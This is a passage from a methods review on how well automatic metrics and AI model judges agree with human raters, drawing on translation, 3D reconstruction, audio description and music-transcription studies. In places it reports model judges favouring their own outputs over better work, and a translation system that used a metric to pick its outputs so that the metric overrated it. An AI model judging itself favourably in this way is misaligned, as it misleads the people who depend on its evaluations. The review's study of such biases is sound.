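| CAST | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 3D-ReGen | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| VIGA | 6 | 4 | 5 |

For photometric loss, the squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48 ÷ 210 = 0.77. For N-CLIP, they add up to 14, so ρ = 0.60.

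| Comparison with the volunteers | Photometric loss | N-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs, by mean rank | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Correct pairs, by first-place share | 11 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Spearman's rho, by mean rank | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Kendall's tau, by mean rank | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Correct pairs without HARMONY, by mean rank | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Photometric loss agrees with the human ordering on one more pair of methods than N-CLIP when the methods are ordered by mean rank, and on one fewer when they are ordered by first-place share. The reversal comes entirely from CAST and 3D-ReGen, which swap places between the two orderings because of a difference of two first places in 300 rankings. These counts therefore can't show which metric is better.

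The correlations also can't establish that either metric works. Six systems can be ordered in 720 ways. Twelve of those orders have a rho of at least 0.886 with the human ranking, and another twelve have a rho of −0.886 or lower, so a metric that ordered the systems at random would get a result this extreme 3.3% of the time. The next possible value, 0.829, is not significant at the 5% level. Random ordering would produce a rho at least as far from zero as 0.77 about 10% of the time, and as 0.60 about 24% of the time.

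Both metrics also benefit from HARMONY's large lead. They rank it first, which gives them five correct pairs, but they order the other five systems only slightly better than chance.

However, counting every pair equally hides a difference between the metrics. The systems' mean ranks are at least 0.8 apart in eleven of the 15 pairs, and photometric loss orders all eleven correctly. Its three mistakes are in the other four pairs, where the mean ranks differ by at most 0.22 and the volunteers' order is doubtful. N-CLIP orders only eight of the eleven correctly, and all three mistakes involve Gen3DSR.

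Sun and colleagues treat Gen3DSR's poor N-CLIP score as a sign that matching an image's low-level appearance doesn't guarantee correct content. But the volunteers ranked Gen3DSR third, well ahead of the three systems below it, which agrees better with its photometric loss than with its N-CLIP score.

The comparison is also imperfect because the metrics cover 300 scenes and the volunteers saw only 20. A metric's average can change noticeably with the choice of scenes. HARMONY's photometric loss is 0.053 over all 300 scenes but 0.046 over ten scenes that Sun and colleagues used for another experiment. Gen3DSR is only 0.001 behind HARMONY on the full set, so their order could easily differ on the volunteers' 20 scenes. Scoring those 20 separately would remove the problem with almost no extra work. It would also let researchers compare the metrics' order with each volunteer's order scene by scene.

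The *Chamfer distance*, a measure of 3D accuracy, does worse. Sun and colleagues calculated it on the 100 synthetic rooms as the average distance between points on the reconstructed surfaces and the nearest points on the true ones. It matches the volunteers' order on ten of the 15 pairs, and on five of the ten that don't include HARMONY. It may still be a good measure of geometry, since volunteers who see a room from one viewpoint can't check the hidden side of a sofa.

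### How researchers have tested metrics

In 2018, Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced LPIPS, a metric that compares two images using the internal signals of an image-recognition network. They showed people a small piece of an image and two distorted versions, and asked which version was closer to the original. A metric's choice was the version it scored as closer. Its credit was the share of people who chose the same version, so it got 0.8 if four out of five did and 0.2 if only one did.

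This scoring accounts for disagreement between people. If five people split 4 to 1 on half of the questions and 3 to 2 on the other half, even a metric that always matches the majority would score only 70%, so a score of 65% would be close to the maximum.

LPIPS is still used, often for tasks very different from its original test. Deng and colleagues tried it on their style-transfer pictures. For each system, they compared LPIPS's ranking of the system's 72 pictures with a ranking derived from raters' answers about content. The average rho was 0.586, the fourth best of 13 existing metrics, which makes LPIPS useful but far from a replacement for raters.

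VBench, a 2024 benchmark for video generation systems, used a system-level test. Raters compared videos in pairs, and the researchers calculated each system's win ratio, counting a tie as half a win. They then calculated a second win ratio, using the metric's scores to decide the winners, and correlated the two across systems. They repeated this for each aspect of quality, such as smooth motion.

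With only four systems, there are 24 possible orders, so a random metric has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the human order and the same chance of reversing it. Even a perfect rank correlation would have a two-sided p-value of 8.3%. High correlations on many aspects are more convincing than on just one, but they all come from the same four systems.

The organizers of the WMT translation contest have tested metrics since 2008 and have changed their method several times. They originally calculated correlations between metric scores and human scores. As *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) recounts, researchers showed in 2020 that these correlations were highly sensitive to outlier systems. In 2021, Kocmi and colleagues introduced pairwise accuracy to solve this problem. An outlier among 20 systems appears in only 19 of the 190 pairs, which limits its influence.

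When human experts score single translations, they often give two the same score, while a metric that calculates scores to several decimal places almost never does. If experts call 40 of 100 pairs a tie, a metric that never predicts ties can get at most 60 right. *Tie calibration*, introduced in 2023, treats two metric scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, and chooses the threshold that maximizes the metric's accuracy.

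*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) cites later research that found such approaches unreliable. Choosing the threshold on the test judgments fits the metric to the answers, which is one reason for caution. In *UrgentMOS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply a threshold to the human scores instead. They count two speech recordings as tied if listeners' average ratings differ by no more than a set amount, then measure how often a metric correctly predicts a tie or which recording wins.

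Pairwise accuracy also penalizes a metric just as much for reversing two nearly equal systems as for preferring a terrible system to an excellent one. Thompson and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with *soft pairwise accuracy*, which WMT adopted the same year. For each pair, a statistical test turns the human scores into a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly they favour A over B. The same test gives a second number for the metric. The metric's credit for the pair is

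1 − |human number − metric number|,

and the final score is the average over all pairs. If the human number is 0.55 and the metric's is 0.45, the two disagree about the winner but the metric still earns 0.90. If the numbers are 0.99 and 0.05, it earns only 0.06. This method would treat photometric loss more kindly than a plain count does, because its three mistakes in the HARMONY study are on pairs that the volunteers barely separated.

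The level of the test makes a large difference in WMT's results. According to *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), the 2024 data covered 21 to 26 systems and 722 to 998 pieces of text in each of three language pairs. *PEAR* (2026) lists scores for several metrics on these data:

| Metric | Soft pairwise accuracy, systems (%) | Tie-calibrated accuracy, single translations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-QE-XXL | 84.9 | 58.0 |
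| MetricX-24-Hybrid-QE-XL | 83.4 | 56.5 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-QE-Large | 80.6 | 56.1 |
| CometKiwi | 73.3 | 54.7 |

The two columns use different formulas, so their values aren't directly comparable. But the gap between the best and worst of these metrics is 11.6 points for systems and only 3.3 for single translations. A metric that is much better for choosing a system may be only slightly better for choosing a translation.

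*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) suggests judging an agreement measure by how easy it is to interpret, how well it separates better metrics from worse ones, and how stable the resulting order is. Researchers are still looking for a good measure for single translations. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* proposes correlating the differences between scores, so that mistakes on nearly equal translations count less.

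The best type of metric can also depend on whether it is judging whole systems or single pieces of text. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models did well at ranking systems, but older metrics that compare a translation with a human reference did better on single pieces of text. The newest findings, which *Hy-MT3* (2026) lists among its references, appeared in October 2026 under the headline "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". If that holds for other tasks, researchers may be able to run a good metric on their own computers.

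### Known defects and human preferences

A metric can detect broken rules without predicting what people prefer. In *AD4EDU*, Psychias and Gao (2026) studied audio descriptions, which tell blind and low-vision students what is on a lecturer's slides. They wrote a standard of 45 rules and collected 400 pairs of descriptions. In 250 pairs, the descriptions conveyed the same facts but differed in one category of rules, such as length or terminology, so the researchers knew which one followed the standard. Four blind or low-vision raters judged all 400 pairs and could rate a pair as equal.

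The metrics include chrF, which counts character sequences shared with a reference description, and LLM-AD-Eval, an AI model that also uses a reference. Psychias and Gao built a mechanical checker for their rules and a rubric metric, in which an AI model applies the standard. The first column of results covers the 250 pairs with a known defect, and the other columns show agreement with each rater's preferences.

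| Metric | Prefers the compliant description (%) | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 88.3 | 72.6 | 53.7 | 67.2 | 60.8 |
| LLM-AD-Eval | 84.3 | 74.8 | 67.8 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
| Mechanical checker | 72.2 | 45.3 | 45.5 | 51.4 | 42.8 |
| chrF | 61.2 | 62.3 | 65.6 | 57.7 | 58.6 |

The mechanical checker usually finds the defect but predicts preferences no better than chance. The rubric finds defects very well, but this result is probably inflated because the defects came from the same six categories that it scores. The rubric's agreement with individual raters ranges from 53.7% to 72.6%, and a single average would have hidden that it is nearly useless for predicting rater 2's choices.

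Some of these percentages exclude many pairs. The rubric gave equal scores to 28% of the defect pairs, and LLM-AD-Eval decided only 83 of the 250. Breaking the rubric's ties at random would lower its accuracy from 88.3% to about 78%. Skipping difficult pairs can raise a metric's accuracy, so researchers should always report how many pairs it decided.

The raters also often disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.14, and on average the other three raters agreed with a given rater on 64.1% of pairs. A metric that agrees with one rater on 60% to 70% of pairs therefore does about as well as another person would. On the 57 pairs where all four raters made the same choice, every metric based on an AI judge agreed with them more than 87% of the time.

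Some of the rubric's disagreements with raters are systematic. In pairs that differed in how they handled pointing phrases such as "this term", its scores matched 89.1% of the raters' choices. In pairs that differed in length, they matched only 16.5%, because the rubric favours short descriptions and the raters preferred long ones. But the raters heard each description on its own. They might have preferred shorter ones in a real lecture, where a long description can overlap with the lecturer's speech.

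Psychias and Gao compared the metrics with *McNemar's test*, which uses only the pairs that one metric gets right and the other gets wrong. In the defect test, the rubric alone was right on 58 pairs and chrF alone on 8, a difference far too large to be luck. The differences in predicting preferences were much harder to confirm, because eleven of the twelve they tested were smaller than the study could reliably detect.

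### Eleven out of seventeen

*RWGBench* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested metrics for AI-written "related work" sections, which explain how a scientific paper fits into earlier research. Six graduate students each completed the same 60 tasks, including 30 comparisons between two sections. A model judge scored the sections' writing quality, and the researchers checked how often the section it scored higher was also the one most students preferred.

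The judge agreed with the human rankings in 11 of the 17 comparisons where both gave a clear result, or 65%. The exact 95% interval runs from roughly 38% to 86%, so the judge's true agreement rate could be below chance or very high. Random guessing would get at least 11 right about 17% of the time.

The paper's table of human validation results shows that the judge was correct in 5 out of 5 comparisons (100%), but this figure covers only those in which at least three quarters of the students who expressed a preference chose the same section. In the other 12 comparisons, the judge was correct 6 times, as expected from guessing. The judge may be reliable when the difference is obvious and useless otherwise, but both groups are too small to be sure.

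The same table uses different subsets for different metrics. Some rows exclude sections that a model wrote without access to earlier papers, some include only strong majorities, and others include only pairs with a large gap in the metric's scores. Each choice can be justified, but a researcher who tries several can easily find one that produces a high percentage. Xie and colleagues give the count behind every percentage, so readers can see the problem. They should also have put the result for all decisive comparisons in the table.

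The judge agreed with two other AI models on 95.3% and 93.4% of the pairs that neither model scored as a tie. This shows that the models apply similar standards, but the students may not share them.

### A test with 24 systems

The music-transcription study offers much stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues tested software that turns piano recordings into sheet music. They combined eight programs that detect notes with three that convert the notes into a score, making 24 systems. Software played the scores, and 106 listeners each made 30 choices between two versions, picking the one that better matched the original recording. The researchers then used the Bradley–Terry model to turn these choices into one strength per system.

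There are 276 pairs of systems. The last column follows from the published values of tau.

| Metric | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Correct pairs, out of 276 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEWS | 0.971 | 0.891 | 261 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge | 0.970 | 0.870 | 258 |
| TWED | 0.924 | 0.790 | 247 |
| DTW | 0.891 | 0.761 | 243 |
| CLaMP 3 (audio) | 0.884 | 0.710 | 236 |

CLEWS and CLaMP 3 compare embeddings of the audio. TWED and DTW line up two recordings in time and add up the remaining differences. All five metrics clearly correlate with the listeners' preferences, since random orders of 24 systems rarely produce a rho above about 0.4. CLEWS is only three pairs ahead of Gemini, and listeners compared each pair fewer than 12 times on average, so the study doesn't establish whether CLEWS or Gemini agrees better with people.

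The result applies only to how the music sounds. Wang and colleagues used a separate metric for how closely the written notes match a reference score, and they didn't test it against musicians' judgments. The two kinds of metric rank different systems highest, so good agreement with human rankings on sound is little evidence of whether a pianist would find the sheet music readable.

### Four errors that make a metric look better than it is

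**Testing on too few systems.** With four systems, even a perfect match between the metric and human rankings is not statistically significant, and with five, only a perfect match is. Adding raters or items makes each system's position more certain but doesn't increase the number of systems being compared. Researchers can add older versions of a system or combine components, as in the music study, but closely related systems provide less evidence than independent ones.

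**One outlier can create the correlation.** HARMONY's first-place share is almost five times the runner-up's. *Pearson's correlation* is especially sensitive to such a gap because it uses scores instead of positions. With the sign reversed so that positive means agreement, the correlation between N-CLIP and first-place share is 0.69 with all six systems but 0.08 without HARMONY. An outlier doesn't always have this effect. For photometric loss, the correlation rises slightly without HARMONY, from 0.65 to 0.73. Recalculating the correlation without each system in turn would reveal whether it depends on one of them.

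A group of similar systems can do the same thing. The 24 music systems form three families, one for each program that converts notes into a score. Suppose listeners preferred every system in the first family to all those in the second, and every system in the second to all those in the third. A metric that ranked the families correctly but ordered the systems within each family at random would then reach a rho of about 0.89, the same as DTW. Reporting the correlation within each family would show whether a metric can also rank the systems in a family.

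Deliberately bad outputs also make a test easier. Yang and colleagues found that their model matched participants on 92.8% of pairs of label arrangements. But they made one of the three arrangements for each object by randomly moving the labels in another, so two thirds of the pairs included a damaged version. A metric that always ranked the damaged version lower and chose at random on the remaining pairs would score 83% if people always ranked the damaged version last.

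Wang and colleagues tried DTW with 14 descriptions of the sound, TWED with 56 combinations of description and settings, and several versions of CLEWS and CLaMP 3. They used the listening results to select the best version of each, then reported its correlation with the same results. With 24 systems, the best of 56 independent, worthless metrics would typically reach a correlation (rho) of only about 0.5, so luck can't explain a correlation of 0.92, but it could explain some of the small gaps between the leading metrics.

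The same practice would be very unreliable with six systems. If 56 independent metrics had no relation to the human rankings, there would still be about a 61% chance that at least one of them reached a rho of 0.886 or higher.

Researchers can avoid this by choosing the version of the metric on one part of the data and testing it on another. The held-out part should be new in the same way as the data the metric will be used on. Psychias and Gao trained a small model on three raters' preferences and tested it once on the fourth rater's, where it matched 70.3% of the choices. This tested the model on a new person, but not on a new type of lecture.

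Deng and colleagues instead held back one style-transfer system at a time. They trained their own metric, ASTRA-Score, on the other eleven systems, then tested whether it put the missing system's 72 pictures in the right order. The average rho was 0.718 for content, 0.714 for style and 0.667 overall. This shows that the metric can separate a new system's better pictures from its worse ones, but not that it would rank the new system correctly against others, which requires comparing pictures from different systems.

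A metric validated on old systems may fail on new ones, which can make mistakes the old ones never made. In *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications*, Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on audio and found that standard metrics matched listeners in some settings but not in others. They cite evidence that PESQ, a long-established measure of speech quality, fails on modern neural vocoders, the programs that produce the sound of synthetic speech. Another common measure, how accurately software can transcribe the speech, can improve while the voice becomes less natural.

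The music study has the same gap, because a new system called Rubato appeared after the listening test finished. CLEWS ranks Rubato sixth of 25, but no listener compared it with the others. It produces sheet music in a single step, unlike the 24 systems in the test, so the high correlation for those systems is weaker evidence about Rubato. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that how listeners would judge Rubato's quality is an open question.

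The risk is greatest when a new system uses the metric itself. Tower-v2-MBR, a system in the 2024 WMT contest, used the metric COMET to choose among its own candidate translations. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) reports that automatic metrics ranked it first for all 11 language pairs, but people did not. The WMT organizers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that their automatic ranking might favour systems that select outputs this way, and said that the human ranking would replace it.

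A small study can check whether a metric's earlier validation still holds for a new system. Researchers can have raters compare the new system with two or three systems from the original test, including one with about the same metric score. If raters clearly prefer one of the two similarly scored systems, the metric doesn't measure something that matters to them.

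## Deciding whom to believe when the metric and the raters disagree

When a metric and human raters rank two systems differently, the raters are sometimes wrong. In the 2020 WMT translation contest, most metrics ranked two systems in the opposite order from the human evaluation. A second human evaluation reversed the first and matched the metrics (Wei and Jia, 2021, *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*).

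### What professional translators saw

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-evaluated ten sets of English-to-German translations and ten sets of Chinese-to-English translations, all from the 2020 contest. Fifteen of the twenty came from machines and five from people.

Six professional translators for each language pair read the translations as whole documents. They highlighted up to five errors in each segment, which is usually a sentence, and labelled each one by type and severity. A minor error added 1 point, a major one that could mislead the reader added 5, and a completely garbled segment added 25. Three translators marked each segment, and a system's score was its average number of points, so lower was better.

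The original WMT raters had instead given each segment an overall score from 0 to 100. They were crowdworkers for Chinese–English and a mix of researchers and translators for English–German. Freitag and colleagues also had new crowdworkers and a separate group of professionals score the translations from 0 to 6. The table, calculated from the published rankings, shows how many pairs of systems each evaluation ranked in the same order as the error marking.

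| Evaluation | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Original WMT ratings | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| New crowdworkers, 0–6 | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Other professionals, 0–6 | 44 of 45 | 44 of 44 |

The Chinese–English totals differ because WMT had not rated one of the human translations and the professionals scored two systems equally.

For Chinese–English, the original ratings agreed with the error marking no better than chance. The original raters ranked the system DiDi second of nine and a human translation last. The professionals ranked DiDi ninth of ten and the two human translations highest, with 3.43 and 3.62 error points against 5.03 for the best machine. In the English–German contest, the original raters ranked last a human translation that linguists had deliberately reworded, while both groups of professionals ranked it third. Freitag and colleagues think less expert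 raters prefer literal translations because these are easier to check.

But expertise can't be the whole explanation. The new English–German crowdworkers matched the professionals on 41 pairs, far more than the researchers and translators who worked for WMT. The WMT evaluation collected fewer than one usable rating per two segments and covered different documents for different systems, so a system could do badly because its documents were harder. The new Chinese–English crowdworkers didn't have that problem and still matched the professionals on only 27 of 45 pairs, so skill probably mattered more for Chinese–English.

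Raters' skill also matters more as systems improve. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies used to justify crowdworkers had tested older, weaker systems. It also argues that raters need to see whole documents, since some errors can't be seen in a single sentence. For example, a rater who sees only one sentence can't tell that the system translated the same name differently in another.

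Almost all the metrics matched the professionals' ranking of the machine systems better than the original human ratings did. For English–German, the metrics' average Kendall's tau was 0.44 against the WMT ratings and 0.64 against the professionals' error marking. For Chinese–English, the averages were 0.31 and 0.44. Some of these correlations could be due to chance, especially for Chinese–English, where the average metric's result was not statistically significant.

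But the metrics failed to show that human translations were better than machine translations, a difference the professionals found easy to see. As a result, when Freitag and colleagues added human translations to the systems, the average tau against the error marking fell to 0.12 and 0.16. In 2020, the metrics were a better guide than the WMT ratings to which machine was best, but not to whether machines had caught up with people.

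Freitag described another disagreement in a keynote at *The 2nd Workshop on Human Evaluation of NLP Systems* (2022), this one about a method in which a translation system generates many candidates and uses a metric to choose one. Experts rated its output significantly higher than that of the standard method, but crowdworkers saw no difference. Tower-v2-MBR, which metrics overrated in 2024, works similarly. Choosing outputs with a metric can therefore improve a system while causing the metric to overrate it.

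### Bias and noise

Wei and Jia explain how a metric can identify the better system more reliably than raters, even if it is a poorer measure of quality. A metric has *bias*: if it scores the wrong system higher, it will keep doing so however many outputs it scores. But it has little noise, so a new set of outputs gives nearly the same result. Wei and Jia assume that human raters are unbiased, meaning right on average, but a small group of them can easily pick the wrong winner by chance.

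Suppose people prefer A to B by 53% to 47%. A study of 100 independent judgments picks the right winner about 73% of the time, counting a tie as half right. A metric that picks the right winner in 75% of such pairs does better. The study needs about 200 judgments to reach 80%. If the 100 judgments come from a few people who each answer many questions, with the design effect of 2.9 assumed earlier for HARMONY, the study is right only about 64% of the time.

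A disagreement is strong evidence against the metric only when the study was large enough for the gap it was trying to measure. If the study is right 73% of the time, the metric is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, then the metric is right in about 53% of their disagreements, which is close to chance. If people instead prefer A by 60% to 40%, 100 independent judgments give the right answer about 98% of the time, and a metric that is still right 75% of the time is right in only about 6% of the disagreements.

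Wei and Jia analysed 1,324 pairs of translation systems from the 2016–2019 WMT contests. BERTScore, which compares embeddings of the words in a translation and a reference, ordered 10.2% of the pairs differently from the human evaluation. Bias accounted for 8.6 percentage points of this and noise in the metric for only 1.3, so scoring more translations would have reduced the disagreement very little. BERTScore was about as accurate as a human evaluation with 600 judgments per system.

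That figure applies only to translation. On a set of automatic summaries, the best metrics disagreed with experts on almost 30% of pairs, and nearly all of the disagreement came from bias. A researcher who wants to trust a metric over a small human study therefore needs evidence that the metric works for that task.

The argument also defines the right answer as the one that an unlimited number of similar raters would give. But the professional translators showed that such raters can also be biased, so more ratings from the same crowdworkers would probably have made their mistakes look more certain.

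### Testing a model judge against people

Model judges are metrics too, but they can follow the same instructions as raters, so researchers often treat them as replacements for people. An early example is the 2023 paper by Rafailov and colleagues that introduced Direct Preference Optimization, a way of training language models on preferences. They used GPT-4 to compare summaries and checked its choices against those of human raters. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, but with a simple prompt it chose longer, more repetitive summaries than people did.

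Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned this kind of comparison into a formal procedure in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It works as follows:

1. Have at least three people and the model judge the same 50 to 100 items.
2. Leave one person out. On each item, compare the model's answer with those of the remaining people, then do the same with the answer of the person left out.
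3. Calculate how often the model matched the others at least as well as the person did, and how often the person matched them at least as well as the model did. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance from the person's figure, because a model is cheaper. The researchers used 10 points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled raters and 20 for experts.
5. Test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than what remains.
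6. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

For example, suppose the model matches the other raters better than an expert does on 15 of 100 items, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The model does at least as well as the expert on 80% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 85%. With an allowance of 20 points for experts, the model has to beat 65%, and the p-value is below 1%. With an allowance of 10 points for crowdworkers, it has to beat 75%, and the p-value is about 20%. The same answers can therefore justify replacing an expert but not a crowdworker, so researchers should choose the allowance before they see the results.

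Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, where raters choose between two chatbots' conversations, a task closer to a ranking study than any of the others. Results also varied within a dataset. For photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour, but the models did poorly on questions about shape.

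In many crowdsourced studies, no group of people has all judged the same set of items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is designed for these studies. It repeatedly draws three human answers for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement among the three falls. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by at most 10%.

Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, and GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where people agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90. Replacing one person with the best model lowered alpha to 0.61.

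One dataset, of small photographs, had known correct answers, which let Omar and colleagues check the test itself. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Passing the test means much less for the outputs that ranking studies usually compare. Alpha was 0.12 for two sets of image preferences, 0.04 for video and 0.01 for one set of synthetic speech. When alpha is below 0.1, a model that answers at random can pass, because adding random answers to nearly random answers changes little. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

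Even then, a pass shows only that the model is about as good as another rater from the same pool. If the raters overlook a kind of error, a model that also overlooks it will do well.

### Where model judges still fail

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had three AI models repeat comparisons that medical specialists had made. The models generally agreed with the specialists about the best system but not about the order of the rest. The average tau was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers.

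Newer models have the same weakness. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research, and grades the results by the standards it expects of people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra when people graded the work, although the two are almost level on Epoch's index of automatic benchmarks.

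A metric can correlate well with human scores and still exaggerate the differences between systems. In *EuroExec* (2026), scores from the model DeepSeek v4-Pro correlated with human scores better than the human evaluators' scores correlated with one another, but the model overrated the best systems and underrated the worst. Such exaggeration can strengthen a correlation, so researchers should also check whether the gaps between systems are the right size.

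Using several model judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six older models ranked one another's answers. The average tau with human rankings was between 0.09 and 0.29 for single models. It rose to 0.36 when the researchers combined the models' rankings into the order that contradicted the fewest of them. Agreement was strongest on mathematics and weaker on creative writing.

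Combining the verdicts of several model judges does not cancel out the mistakes they share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models gave the same wrong answer as another automatic judge in 242 of 252 verdicts on cases where that judge was confidently wrong. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), one model's coherence ratings had a kappa of 0.76 with another model's but 0.21 with experts'. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a majority vote of eight models was less accurate than one small model trained on human preferences. Three model judges that all disagree with the raters may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

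### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

Researchers don't have to choose between many cheap judgments and a few human ones. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a human sample to estimate the judge's bias and remove it:

corrected share = judge's share on all items + (human share − judge's share on the sample).

Suppose a model judge compares A and B on 10,000 items and chooses A on 58%. The researchers draw 400 of these items at random and have a different person judge each one. On this sample, people choose A 208 times (52%) and the model chooses it 236 times (59%). The model's share for A is 7 points too high, and subtracting those points from 58% gives a corrected share of 51%. This is close to a tie, not the clear win for A that the model's choices suggested.

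The correction also has a margin of error, which depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about individual items. If they disagree on 80 of the 400, the margin is about 4.4 points, compared with 4.9 for the human sample alone, so the 10,000 automatic judgments add about as much information as 90 more human ones. If they disagree on only 20 items, the margin is about 2.4 points, which would otherwise take nearly 1,700 human judgments.

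In a close contest, this simple correction helps only if the judge agrees with people on more than about 75% of items. Below that, it gives a wider margin of error than ignoring the judge. Many of the metrics described earlier fall short of 75%. Later versions of the method avoid this problem by giving a poor judge less weight.

The sample has to be random because a judge's bias on easy items may differ from its bias on hard ones. The correction adjusts the result to match the raters' judgments, so it can't remove the raters' own biases.

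### Checks to make, in order

In HARMONY, for example, N-CLIP ranks Gen3DSR last of the six systems that volunteers compared, but the volunteers ranked it third. Deciding which ranking to believe should start with the checks that take the least effort.

1. Calculate whether noise could explain the disagreement. The volunteers barely separated SAM3D and Gen3DSR, so photometric loss could be right to reverse them. But Gen3DSR's mean rank is 0.81 ahead of the next system's, which is too much for noise to explain even with a design effect of 2.9.
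2. Compare what the metric measures with what the raters judged. Where the two differ, as they did over length in the audio-description study by Psychias and Gao, both results can be correct, and researchers should report both. For HARMONY, a follow-up question about objects alone would make a fairer comparison with N-CLIP than the volunteers' overall ranking.
3. Run the metric on exactly the outputs that the raters saw, which for HARMONY means the volunteers' 20 rooms. With a model judge, show each pair in both orders as well. Psychias and Gao found that Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its preference in 14.7% of 2,961 pairs when they swapped the order.
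4. Find out whether the raters could see the difference. Add some outputs with known faults, or have a few specialists repeat part of the study. For HARMONY, these could be people who build 3D rooms for a living.
5. Ask whether a system has exploited the metric. If its developers trained it on the metric or used the metric to choose its outputs, a high score is no longer independent evidence. Score the systems again with a different kind of metric that the developers didn't use, and see whether the lead survives. A model judge should not decide a contest that includes its own outputs.
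6. If the disagreement remains, look for better evidence than either side has provided. Sun and colleagues have exact 3D models of the synthetic rooms, which can settle a dispute about geometry but not one about realism. For questions without an objective answer, have experts mark errors in a random sample of the disputed items without telling them either verdict. Include some items on which the metric and the raters agreed, because both may be wrong.

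Experts can review a fairly small number of individual items. If they agree with the metric on 28 of 40 disputed items, the 95% interval for the metric's share is about 55% to 82%, which suggests that the metric is right more often than the raters when they disagree.

Ranking whole systems takes much more work. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a study needs about 950 expert ratings per system for English–German, and 3,700 for Chinese–English, for its ranking to agree with their full results at an average tau of 0.9. They found it more efficient to rate three consecutive sentences from each of many documents than to rate long passages from a few. Using the same sentences for every system was also more efficient.

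## What raters' preferences leave out

A ranking study can use attentive raters, plenty of items and strong competitors and still favour the wrong system. Raters may reward something other than the quality they were asked to judge, such as a confident tone when the question was about accuracy. Or the display may hide that quality. HARMONY's volunteers compared pictures of each room, so they couldn't tell whether a designer could walk around it or move the furniture. Recruiting more raters solves neither problem, because the new raters would have similar tastes and see the same display.

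Most of the evidence comes from written answers, which researchers can check against facts. It applies to images, speech and animation partly by analogy.

### Confident wording and citations

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative and persuasive for some answers and cautious and uncertain for others. Crowdworkers, who were told to look things up on Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers then checked a smaller sample themselves.

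| Tone the model was to use | Answers with a factual error, crowdworkers (%) | Answers with a factual error, researchers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. If the researchers were right, the crowdworkers caught at most one in eleven of the faulty authoritative answers, but up to about half of the faulty cautious ones.

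The researchers' percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 50 to 60 answers per row, so they don't establish that authoritative answers contained more errors. The researchers also designed the experiment, which makes them imperfect judges. But neither problem could plausibly explain a gap as large as 2.2% versus 24.6%.

In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to score 900 answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality and another group to mark ten kinds of error in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text lowered it much less, so a system can earn a high overall score while getting facts wrong.

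Even when raters are asked about accuracy separately, their general impression of an answer can affect their accuracy rating, which psychologists call the *halo effect*. When the crowdworkers saw an answer to a different question, they marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, although being irrelevant doesn't make an answer less accurate. It is safer to have one group check the facts and another judge the style.

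The order of the questions also affects the scores. Crowdworkers who had just gone through the list of errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than did scores from people who hadn't seen the list. Researchers can use this to make raters pay attention to accuracy, but the scores will then be a poorer guide to what ordinary users like.

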